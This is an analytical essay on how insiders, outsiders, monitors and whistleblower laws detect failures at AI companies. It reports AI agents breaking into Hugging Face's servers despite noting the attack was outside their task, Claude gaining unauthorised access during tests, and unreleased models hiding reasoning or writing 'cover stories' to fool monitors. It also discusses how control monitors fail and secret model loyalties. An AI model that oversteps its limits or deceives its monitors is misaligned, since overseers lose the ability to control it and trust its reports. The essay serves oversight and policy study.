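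Outsiders notice damage to their own systems and have no reason to keep it quiet, but they need insiders to explain the cause. In the Hugging Face case, neither side fully understood what had happened until they talked. A developer could help the two sides talk sooner by giving websites a contact who can check whether a strange visitor is one of its agents.

Speed is a harder problem. The whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied usually reported wrongdoing that lasted for years, but an OpenAI employee troubled by the June alert had two weeks before the break-in. Once agents could run their own commands on one of Hugging Face's machines, they gained control across several groups of its servers in less than 13 hours. Nobody could have gone to a regulator and got a response in that time, so only an internal report to someone with the power to stop the test would have been useful.

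Software can read the agents' reasoning faster than people can. OpenAI says the monitor it now runs on models' chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans so openly, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and using what it learned to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. Such a monitor would also be less useful with a model that did not reveal its plans in its reasoning.

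An earlier alert might not have prevented the attack either. People investigated the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and let the test continue. OpenAI is now building a system to end a test automatically if the staff it alerts do not respond within a short time. That would help if nobody responded, but people did respond to the June alert.

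## Failures that no employee is placed to see

Several people at OpenAI saw signs of trouble in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but nobody connected the signs in time. Some failures would leave employees with far less evidence. A model might behave well whenever it could tell people were watching, or a product might cause harm in millions of homes that never contact the company. Braver or better protected staff would make little difference to most of these failures, because detection fails before anyone has something to report.

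### Misalignment that a model hides

OpenAI's agents discussed their plans openly in writing, but a model that concealed its aims would leave ordinary-looking records. Any other trace would be in the numbers inside the model, which people can't read directly. An engineer could read the logs carefully and find nothing wrong.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger that a model might misuse its access to an organisation's systems, for example by altering the results of safety research. The company raised its rating of this risk from very low in February to low in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Much of the company's argument depends on the claim that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning that they probably can't deliberately evade its checks. Anthropic had seen no sign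 of severe hidden misalignment, but this is reassuring only if such misalignment would have produced signs the company could see.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being seriously misaligned. If tests would expose the problem nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. If the model is good at recognising tests, so that they would expose the problem only two times out of ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 8%. The calculation is the same as the one for employees' silence about fraud. Staff would see the same clean result with either detection rate, so they couldn't work out from it which rate applies, however many of them read it.

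Three METR researchers examined Anthropic's argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training methods. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

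Reassurance based on a model's limited abilities stops being valid as models improve. If a later model were both misaligned and more capable, Anthropic's staff might run the same tests, get the same clean results and have no reason to report a problem.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They lacked the employee-like access that METR later received, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The internal version contained examples that the company had withheld from the public, which gave the reviewers a lower opinion of Anthropic's monitoring than the public evidence would have.

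Employees can't report a hidden aim that nobody has found, but staff who had read the internal version could have reported that the monitoring was weak. Employees may be able to warn that their company would miss a dangerous model even when they can't tell whether it has one.

METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in the spring, when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. It pointed to minor misbehaviour that the company's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected that more remained undetected. It also thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

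A model that stays inside the company never goes through that trial. In July, Anthropic had such a model, known as Model 2, which it had no plans to release.

### When the written reasoning is misleading

Reading the chain of thought has been one of the main ways to check what a model is doing. In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI talked to Axios about the companies' unreleased models. They said the most advanced of these models had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them (Mills 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*).

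In one respect this is a success for insiders, since outsiders can't examine an unreleased model. But a researcher can call a chain of thought a cover story only after finding evidence that it is false, such as a mismatch between the model's explanation and what it did. Nobody can count the cover stories that went undetected, so Mills's sources could be right that the problem exists without knowing how common it is.

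Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, also expects written reasoning to become less useful, because models may do more of their thinking without putting it into words (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

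The alternative is to inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it works. Anthropic's team spent years trying to fully explain how a model's parts produce its behaviour, which has proved difficult. The team has had more success with tools that translate internal activity into text, and the company now bases some of its monitors on them. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

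Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words would give a worried employee evidence that is hard to interpret. Imagine that a model completes a routine coding task, apparently correctly, while the tool translates part of its internal activity as "they won't check this". The model may have hidden a flaw in the code, it may have accurately predicted that nobody would run an optional test, or the translation may be wrong. A competent colleague could defend any of these readings, and unless someone finds a flaw in the code, the employee has no equivalent of the false invoice in a fraud case to settle the argument.

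Inspecting the training data may not reveal the cause either, because data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026).

Outside evaluators sometimes find what staff have missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities (cited in Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026).

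Hidden aims are harder to find than gaps in a monitoring system, however, and evaluators have no special tool for finding them. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that scientists with no stake in an AI company can judge it.

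Anthropic has allowed only some of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

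People could also disagree about whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An employee with full access to the same data might not have known whether there was anything to report.

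### From fifty witnesses to five

Other failures would be easy to recognise if enough people were there to see them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have usually needed many helpers, such as soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, any of whom might refuse or warn somebody. If AI systems could do this work, a leader would need far fewer people. They also fear that someone might secretly train a model to be loyal to one person, or that a few leaders might keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

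The same change inside an AI company would mean fewer witnesses. A chief executive who wanted to build a secret loyalty into a model might once have needed fifty engineers to prepare the data, run the training and test the result. If AI agents did most of this, five engineers might be enough. The agents would still leave a trace, but the second step of the detection chain would depend on very few people.

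The effect of that reduction depends on how likely each person is to report effectively. The table again assumes that the witnesses decide independently.

| Each witness's chance of reporting effectively | Chance that at least one of fifty does | Chance that at least one of five does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99% | 41% |
| 5% | 92% | 23% |
| 2% | 64% | 10% |
| 1% | 39% | 5% |

When reporting is rare, cutting the number of witnesses to a tenth cuts the chance of exposure almost as much.

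Moving along a row may also overstate the chance of exposure, because leaders who wanted secrecy would keep the five people they trusted most, not a random five of the fifty. If each of those five had a 2% chance of reporting instead of 10%, cutting the group from fifty to five would lower the chance of exposure from over 99% to about 10%.

Small groups have one advantage, because five engineers can't easily assume that somebody else will speak. But if each of fifty people has a 10% chance of reporting effectively, each of the five would need a 65% chance to make at least one effective report as likely. In Choo and colleagues' laboratory game, even lone insiders, who risked very little, spoke up less than 65% of the time.

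A company can lose potential witnesses to misconduct without intending to. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints about Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation. One is that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers ordinary business. He may be right, but *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay on the use of AI systems to report misconduct, points out that employees may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice a theft or a breach of a safety framework. An employee who only reads a weekly summary of the agents' changes can report much less about them than one who made the changes.

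Security is another reason for companies to keep projects small. Rules that stop teams from seeing each other's work make theft harder, but they also exclude colleagues from other teams who might have asked awkward questions. A company may still be right to restrict access to its most dangerous model.

### What companies could disclose about internal models

If regulators knew which projects to ask about, they could detect some of the failures that employees no longer witness. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and to submit quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a description of how a model has been used, including to develop and oversee other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the law nor the code specifies what a company must disclose about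 internal deployment.

One proposal would have companies state roughly how many employees can use an internal model and how senior they are. Companies would also disclose how long their agents work without human direction, what share of changes to their training process a human expert reviews, and whether they have tested the model's ability to fool its monitors.

The number of people with access would be especially useful because a regulator could track it over time. If 400 employees could use last year's internal model and only 12 can use this year's, the company may have improved its security or may have something to hide, and the regulator would know to ask why the number fell. A false figure would also give an employee something definite to report, since checking it requires no expertise in misalignment.

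Companies have some reasonable objections to publishing this information. Details of internal work could help competitors or push them to automate their own research faster, and a description of the safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only summaries and sharing the details in confidence with regulators and trusted outsiders.

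That would deal with most of the commercial worry, but a small group determined to hide a project could leave it off the form. Outsiders would then need evidence that the group didn't control. Charnock and colleagues also want companies to disclose how much of their computing power goes to internal models. A large secret project would need a lot of computing power, so the people who run data centres and pay the electricity bills could be useful witnesses even if they had never seen the model, because they might notice a gap between the total and what the disclosed projects use.

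Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already let an outside organisation, METR, assess the risks from agents they used internally, in a trial for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But companies can still choose how far to bind themselves. Calvin also complains that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", which supplements its main safety policy, has no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replied that the framework was necessary for flexibility.

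### Harm spread over millions of users

Staff who review conversations see one user at a time, so they have almost no chance of noticing a small effect on a very large number of people.

Suppose one in every 1,000 users of a chatbot would develop a gambling problem in a given year anyway, and the chatbot's advice raises the rate to 1.1 in 1,000. Among 100 million users, the chatbot would cause 10,000 extra cases. But a reviewer who followed 1,000 users for the year would expect to see one case without the effect and 1.1 with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the company would have to compare about 1.6 million users with 1.6 million similar people who didn't use the chatbot.

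A large company has enough users to compare rates of gambling problems between people who use its product and people who don't, but it doesn't normally know who has developed a problem, and it has no records of people who never use the product. It can easily compare two versions of the same product, as OpenAI did with its flattering GPT-4o update, but if both versions do the same harm, the test shows no difference between them.

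Staff can see harm in company data when signs of it appear in conversations and someone has decided to count them. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. No reviewer could have estimated that number from an impression formed by reading conversations.

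The estimate doesn't show how many of these people ChatGPT helped, how many it harmed and how many would have felt the same without it. But once a company keeps such a count, its employees can see whether the number rises after an update, and can show a regulator the chart if managers ignore the rise. Without a count, an employee can only report that nobody is measuring the problem. That is hard to make urgent, and managers may have a reason not to start counting, because a record of harm could later help someone sue the company.

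Staff at an AI company may be among the last to know about harm that never appears in a conversation, such as a marriage that breaks up or a student who stops learning to write. Doctors, teachers and public health researchers are better placed to see it. But they usually can't tell how much each person used a chatbot or what it said, so somebody would have to combine their evidence with the company's while properly protecting users' privacy.

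### Harm that no single company's data shows

Five employers each use an AI system to screen job applicants, and each system rejects 20% of them. If the systems decide independently, only about one in 3,000 people who apply to all five is rejected every time (0.2⁵). If the systems run on nearly identical models and reject the same people, one in five is rejected every time.

Every employer sees a 20% rejection rate either way. An honest and observant employee at any of the five, or at a company that built one of the systems, could check the figures for years without noticing that some people had become almost unemployable. The evidence exists, but it is split among different companies, so nobody sees all of it. A labour regulator or a researcher could find the pattern by collecting all five employers' decisions. The same would be true if many companies' pricing systems learned to react to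 each other in ways that raised prices for everyone.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, like one whose weights are stolen, cannot see how people alter and use their copies or take those copies back.

When a company publishes a model's weights, its employees can help most before the release. They can test how easily an outsider could remove the safeguards, and report it if managers publish the model despite an alarming result. After the release, other people have to watch for misuse. A site such as Hugging Face can examine altered copies that users upload there, and a cloud company might notice a customer running one for a suspicious purpose. If someone alters a copy at home and keeps it there, others may not find out until a victim calls the police.

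### Secret projects and countries without protection

Employees of a secret government project may see a failure and understand it, but the chain fails at the fourth step because telling an outsider could put them in prison. By the strict definition this is not a structural gap, since staff with full protection could report. But nobody outside the country can give them that protection. New company contracts or a California law would not help an engineer whose own government treats her disclosure as a crime.

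She could still report internally, though perhaps only to the officials who had ordered the project. Some countries offer a little more recourse. In the United States, intelligence staff can take classified concerns to an inspector general and, under certain conditions, to the intelligence committees of Congress.

Some people speak out despite secrecy, as the intelligence staff in Beri and Baker's sample did. But the sample consists of mostly American successes, so it is a poor guide to what would happen in a country without a free press or independent courts.

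The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme is a less encouraging example. The country signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly developed them on a huge scale. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, but almost none of them had a safe way to speak out, so Western governments began to grasp its size only when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

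Governments can look for another country's secret AI project without an insider by searching satellite images for large data centres or tracking sales of AI chips. These methods may show that the project exists and its rough size. They can't show whether the staff test their models properly or whether a model has begun to deceive the staff, so a defector might still be the only source of that information.

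### Whether better tools would let staff see more

One reply is that staff will see more as their monitoring tools improve, and there is already good evidence for this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of its hacking ability. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the internet.

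Anthropic looked for further cases in about 481 million records of its models' activity. Software picked out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious. Employees could not practically have done this review by hand, because one person spending a minute on each of the 9.2 million records would have needed more than 70 years of full-time work.

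How Anthropic found the fourth case is less reassuring. An earlier search had covered about 141,000 records from tests in which staff believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search tool could examine only the records staff selected, and they had overlooked some tests, including one from January 2026. They discovered the omission in August, while gathering records requested by METR, an outside evaluator. By then, the evidence had been in the company's files for about seven months.

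A tool also has to be running to detect a failure. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but The Next Web reported that they did not run on 133 million conversations with the company's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. A filter that isn't running raises no alarms, so anyone who judged safety by the number of alarms would have thought those months unusually safe. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company report that described this lapse also described unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources running without monitoring.

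Employees are well placed to report lapses like these, because the lapses leave clear records and employees can recognize them without a theory of a model's goals. Better tools should also help employees find more cases like the four break-ins, where a search could detect what the model did.

Hidden misalignment is harder to detect, because the tools have to improve faster than the models' ability to evade them. Judging by the two models Lindsey mentions, tools that examine written reasoning seem to be falling behind. Tools that examine internal activity may do better, and Anthropic is right to invest in them, but staff can't yet treat a clean result as proof that a model is aligned. Having Claude review Claude's records is also risky, because if the reviewing model shares a fault with the model under review, it might overlook the behaviour that matters.

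Better monitoring would help least in detecting harm outside the company. If five employers' models rejected the same people, even perfect monitoring of every model would not reveal the overlap unless somebody combined the results.

### Whether AI systems could report wrongdoing

If AI agents take over work that employees used to do, perhaps they can also report the misconduct those employees would have seen. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that companies give their internal agents a reporting channel and train them to use it.

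In one of its examples, a company asks an agent to make a training process more efficient. While reading the code, the agent discovers that an outside account can open unreleased models. It traces the change to the employee who gave it the task, who has also switched off the alerts for unauthorised access. The agent sends the evidence to the company's whistleblowing channel without telling him.

An agent in this position has advantages over a human colleague. It may read thousands of files that no person would open, and it has no career or finances at risk. It would also be present where automation had replaced people. Models already do something similar without being asked. In a passage the essay quotes, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes behaved like a whistleblower in scenarios where an organisation was deliberately concealing serious harm. Anthropic regards this as unintended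 and advises customers against putting the model in such situations with powerful tools.

Agents might raise too many false alarms. If a company's agents carried out a million tasks a day and wrongly reported one in every 10,000, reviewers would receive 100 mistaken accusations daily, and a true one could get lost among them. Agents may also lack context that any employee would have. In another example from the essay, an agent notices that somebody has removed three cases from a safety test because they were unreliable. Before reporting possible sabotage, a sensible agent would check who had approved the change. It would find that two senior engineers had, and that better cases had replaced the old ones.

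To investigate a colleague discreetly, an agent might need a private workspace and a way to hide its reasoning from the person it was working for. A misaligned model could use both to plan something harmful. *AIs as Whistleblowers* sensibly recommends letting the company's monitors and the people who review the reports see the workspace and the reasoning, but this protects the company only while those people are honest and the monitoring works.

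An agent can also recognise that something is wrong and still take part. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face noted that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. A reporting channel and some training might have changed what they did, but an agent that ignores a limit on its own behaviour may not be a good choice to enforce limits on others.

According to the essay, AI reporting will probably be most useful, for now, against misconduct by people, because staff can usually directly inspect and correct a model that is at fault. The essay also acknowledges that ordinary monitoring might have caught much of the misconduct anyway, since software can already read far more than a human auditor can.

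Having many copies of a model helps much less than having many employees. A company might run 10,000 copies, but they would share the same training and probably the same blind spots, so as witnesses they may be closer to one than to 10,000. Anyone who controlled the training could also silence all of them at once. A chief executive who planned to misuse the model would have an obvious reason to silence them, as would a government with a secret project. Companies in general have little commercial reason to install a system that might report them, and *AIs as Whistleblowers* suggests that regulators may have to require them to.

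Outside evaluators could test the system by staging misconduct and checking whether a report arrived. The staging would have to be convincing, because a model that recognised the test might report the staged misconduct but not real misconduct.

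## What happens when AI staff report

An employee who reports a problem risks more than an AI agent does. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, while they say their contact with outsiders was part of their work.

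### The dismissals at OpenAI

The timing of the dismissals was awkward for OpenAI. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, recalls that on 12 September Sam Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators employee-like access. On 29 September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments included working with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissals became public two days later. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is not neutral, but these dates are a matter of record.

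OpenAI has described the offence only in general terms. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct, and that it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports a slightly different statement, that the mishandling of information "went beyond" the three researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that some of it did concern that work. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

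The researchers responded on 8 October with a joint letter and separate posts. They say OpenAI did not give them all the same reasons. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the two outside organisations that examined the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. He also says that nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, and that the company put nothing in writing.

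Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had been trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable, which would have been hard to do without talking to people outside OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues write that board members and top executives knew about this work, and that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

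Wang's case seems to have had little to do with evaluators. She says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed that access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. She says she then clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter dated 29 October from twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives. According to the letter, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had switched on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on the encrypted messaging app Signal. Greenblatt was one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The lawmakers asked OpenAI what the researchers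 had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to dismiss them.

OpenAI hasn't published the rule that each person broke, and outsiders can't tell whether it has treated other employees the same way. The researchers deny passing confidential information to anyone outside the company and being the source of a September article in The Information about a technique that supposedly made OpenAI's models harder to monitor.

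Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak could have had a mandate to talk to METR and still have told it something he wasn't supposed to, or used a prohibited channel. People commonly use disappearing messages for privacy as well as to hide things, and once the messages are gone, neither side may be able to show what they contained. But the researchers write that OpenAI was still working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while that investigation was under way. If so, it matters a great deal whether the rule Korbak allegedly broke existed at the time.

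OpenAI had given a similar reason for dismissing Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, after he sent a draft to outside researchers. Two disputed cases don't establish that the company punishes people for raising concerns, but its remaining staff have little other evidence to use when deciding how frankly to talk to an outsider.

### What an evaluator loses when staff are careful

The dismissals matter for detection mainly because of Korbak's job. An evaluator new to a company doesn't know what records exist, which ones somebody has left out, or which engineer remembers a strange result from May. The technical contact can tell them. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, at first received too narrow a selection of the agents' records. A contact who points out such a gap without being asked can help more than another week of reading.

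A contact who is afraid of saying too much can stay safe by answering only what the evaluator asks. The evaluator will then hear nothing false, but may never learn about a record they didn't know to ask for. Outsiders would struggle to notice that contacts were volunteering less, since the company could hold as many meetings and hand over as many documents as before.

It is hard to say how many people at OpenAI have become more careful. Korbak and colleagues write that their former coworkers are afraid to speak, but they were no longer at the company to see this, and they have an obvious interest in the argument. OpenAI showed NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

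Staff can't tell from the memo what is allowed. If they have to guess why a colleague was dismissed, they are likely to avoid anything that resembles the suspected offence, including conversations the company wants them to have. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons not to publish details about former employees, but it could still tell current staff in writing what they may discuss with evaluators and on which apps, which is one of the things the three asked for.

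The lawmakers' letter also describes a warning that led to no dismissal and apparently no change. Citing the *New York Times*, it says that two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Greg Casar, the congressman who led the group.

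If this is accurate, a failure to recognize the signs only partly explains why they were missed for weeks before the attack. On-call staff didn't understand what the agents were doing in June, but other employees had already warned that the company might miss something like it. The outside investigation could not have been expected to discover these warnings, because OpenAI had excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the scope. The public learned of them from a newspaper.

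### What California's law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has whistleblower rules that protect reports about certain dangers and about violations of the Act. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

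The danger has to be a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of the following:

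- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Violations are easier to identify. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state, normally within 15 days. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as death or injury caused by losing control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and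 shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53 protects only those AI company employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak would very probably qualify, but Shane Jones, who found Copilot Designer's faults in his spare time, probably would not. The definition doesn't mention contractors. Someone it leaves out can turn to an older California law, which protects any employee who tells a government agency or a manager about something they reasonably believe breaks the law. That would protect an accountant who reported that the company was ignoring its framework, but not one who reported a danger that broke no rule.

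A covered employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel, give whoever filed a report monthly updates on its response, and show the reports to its directors and officers at least quarterly.

This list does not include journalists or outside evaluators, so Korbak's conversations with METR would not count as protected reports under SB 53, even if they had been entirely about a catastrophic risk. He might have a case if he had raised the same concerns with his managers and could show that this contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. Such a lawsuit could force the company to say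 exactly what he did.

### Five reports under SB 53

If a safety tester at a large developer goes to the attorney general, the tester's protection depends on what the report is about.

| What the tester reports | Does SB 53 protect the report? |
|---|---|
| The company spent one week on a test that its framework says takes four | Clearly |
| Managers released a model after tests showed that it gives expert help with making a dangerous virus | Clearly |
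| Too many employees can copy a model's weights | Doubtful |
| An agent left its test environment and broke into another company's servers | Doubtful |
| The company's leaders are reckless | No |

The shortened test is the easiest case because the framework includes a number to check. If the framework's only promise were "appropriate" testing, the report would be doubtful, because such a vague promise is hard to break. In either case, the tester doesn't have to be right, because the Act requires only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation.

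An overruled finding that a model could help with a biological weapon counts, because such help is on the Act's list and a virus could kill far more than 50 people. Managers might argue, perhaps correctly, that their safeguards had dealt with the danger, but a tester with a bad result would still have good grounds for concern. Most of the overruled warnings that have become public would not qualify. Violent pictures and a flattering chatbot are not catastrophic risks under the Act. The killer in Tumbler Ridge had eight victims, well below the threshold, and described shootings, which do not involve any of the listed weapons.

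It is doubtful that the Act covers reports of weak security, because it treats a theft as a critical safety incident only after somebody has been harmed. A tester could argue that storing a very dangerous model badly is a catastrophic risk, since the definition of that term mentions storage. They would have a stronger case if the developer's framework promised to limit access to 50 people and 400 had it, because large developers have to describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights.

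The runaway agent fits two entries on the list, since it evaded its developer's control and carried out a cyberattack. But the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and there is no sign that it did anything close to $1 billion of damage, so the tester would have to argue that an agent capable of this could plausibly do much worse. That argument is reasonable, but a court might want evidence about the particular model.

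The tester's general complaint that leaders are reckless isn't protected because it isn't about a specific danger or violation. The tester could often turn it into a protected report by describing the events that led them to that opinion.

### Protection in Europe and Washington

The European Union protects more people. Since 2 August 2026 its whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff as well as employees, provided they learned of the breach through work and had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. They can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. They can also go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if the public is in imminent danger.

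European law is also clearer about weak security, because the AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to protect them adequately against theft. An engineer in San Francisco can use the secure reporting channel that the EU's AI Office opened in November 2025. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, which may not help her much if her employer fires her in California.

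The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would cover contractors and former employees, and would protect reports to Congress as well as to regulators. It explicitly covers reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and of failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if no one has broken a law. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber, and it will lapse if this Congress does not pass it before ending on 3 January 2027.

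### What a resignation tells a regulator

None of these laws does much to address the kind of warning that attracted the most attention in 2026. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he warned that AI could cause human extinction. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

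Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that someone is sincere, but weaker evidence that they are right. NPR reports that the Hugging Face attack contributed to Coxon's resignation. The attack happened at another company and was public knowledge, so at least part of his alarm didn't depend on inside information.

People with similar access also draw different conclusions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. He stayed despite being worried about the future, so a count of resignations would be a poor measure of how worried a company's researchers are.

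When someone says a company's culture is broken, a regulator can ask what they saw, though it can't fine the company for the culture itself. Robinson's job would make him an unusually useful witness. He could say whether anyone had removed a bad result from a draft, or whether managers had approved a report before the tests were finished. If he gave a date and a document, the attorney general could investigate a possible false statement under SB 53. If he had nothing specific to add, the regulator would learn that his warning was mainly an opinion about where the company was heading.

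Such an interview should happen soon after a researcher leaves, because they lose access the same day and know less about the company's newest models each month.

### When the employee is wrong

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing the company's chatbot model LaMDA for hateful or discriminatory language, concluded that the model was sentient. He took his concern to Google's executives, who looked into it and rejected it. Google put him on leave, the *Washington Post* published his story in June, and Google dismissed him in July for breaking its employment and data security policies.

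LaMDA did write, as Lemoine reported, that it was a person and was afraid of being switched off. But a model trained on human writing and asked leading questions about its feelings would probably write such things whether or not it had feelings. The transcript was therefore very weak evidence of sentience, and almost all the experts who commented thought Lemoine was mistaken. There is no agreed test for sentience that could settle the question.

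His access gave him little advantage in judging the question, because once he had published the conversations, a philosopher or a linguist could assess them about as well as he could. The same could happen whenever staff report an interpretation of a model's behaviour, such as when an engineer reads a hostile plan into an ambiguous chain of thought. It is much less likely when they report a fact, such as that a test took a week.

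Companies and regulators can limit the damage from mistaken reports by checking what employees report quickly and privately. Punishing honest mistakes would deter useful reports, because an employee who is 30% sure of a serious danger should usually report it, even though most such reports will be wrong. SB 53 and the EU directive protect people who had reasonable grounds for a report, even if they turn out to be wrong.

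Nobody knows how often whistleblowers in general are wrong. The SEC received 24,980 tips and made 47 awards in its 2024 financial year, but that ratio, fewer than one award per 500 tips, doesn't measure the share of tips that were any good. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the tips, which leaves about 11,000 from everyone else. Most of the awards were for tips from earlier years, because a case has to finish before the SEC pays anyone.

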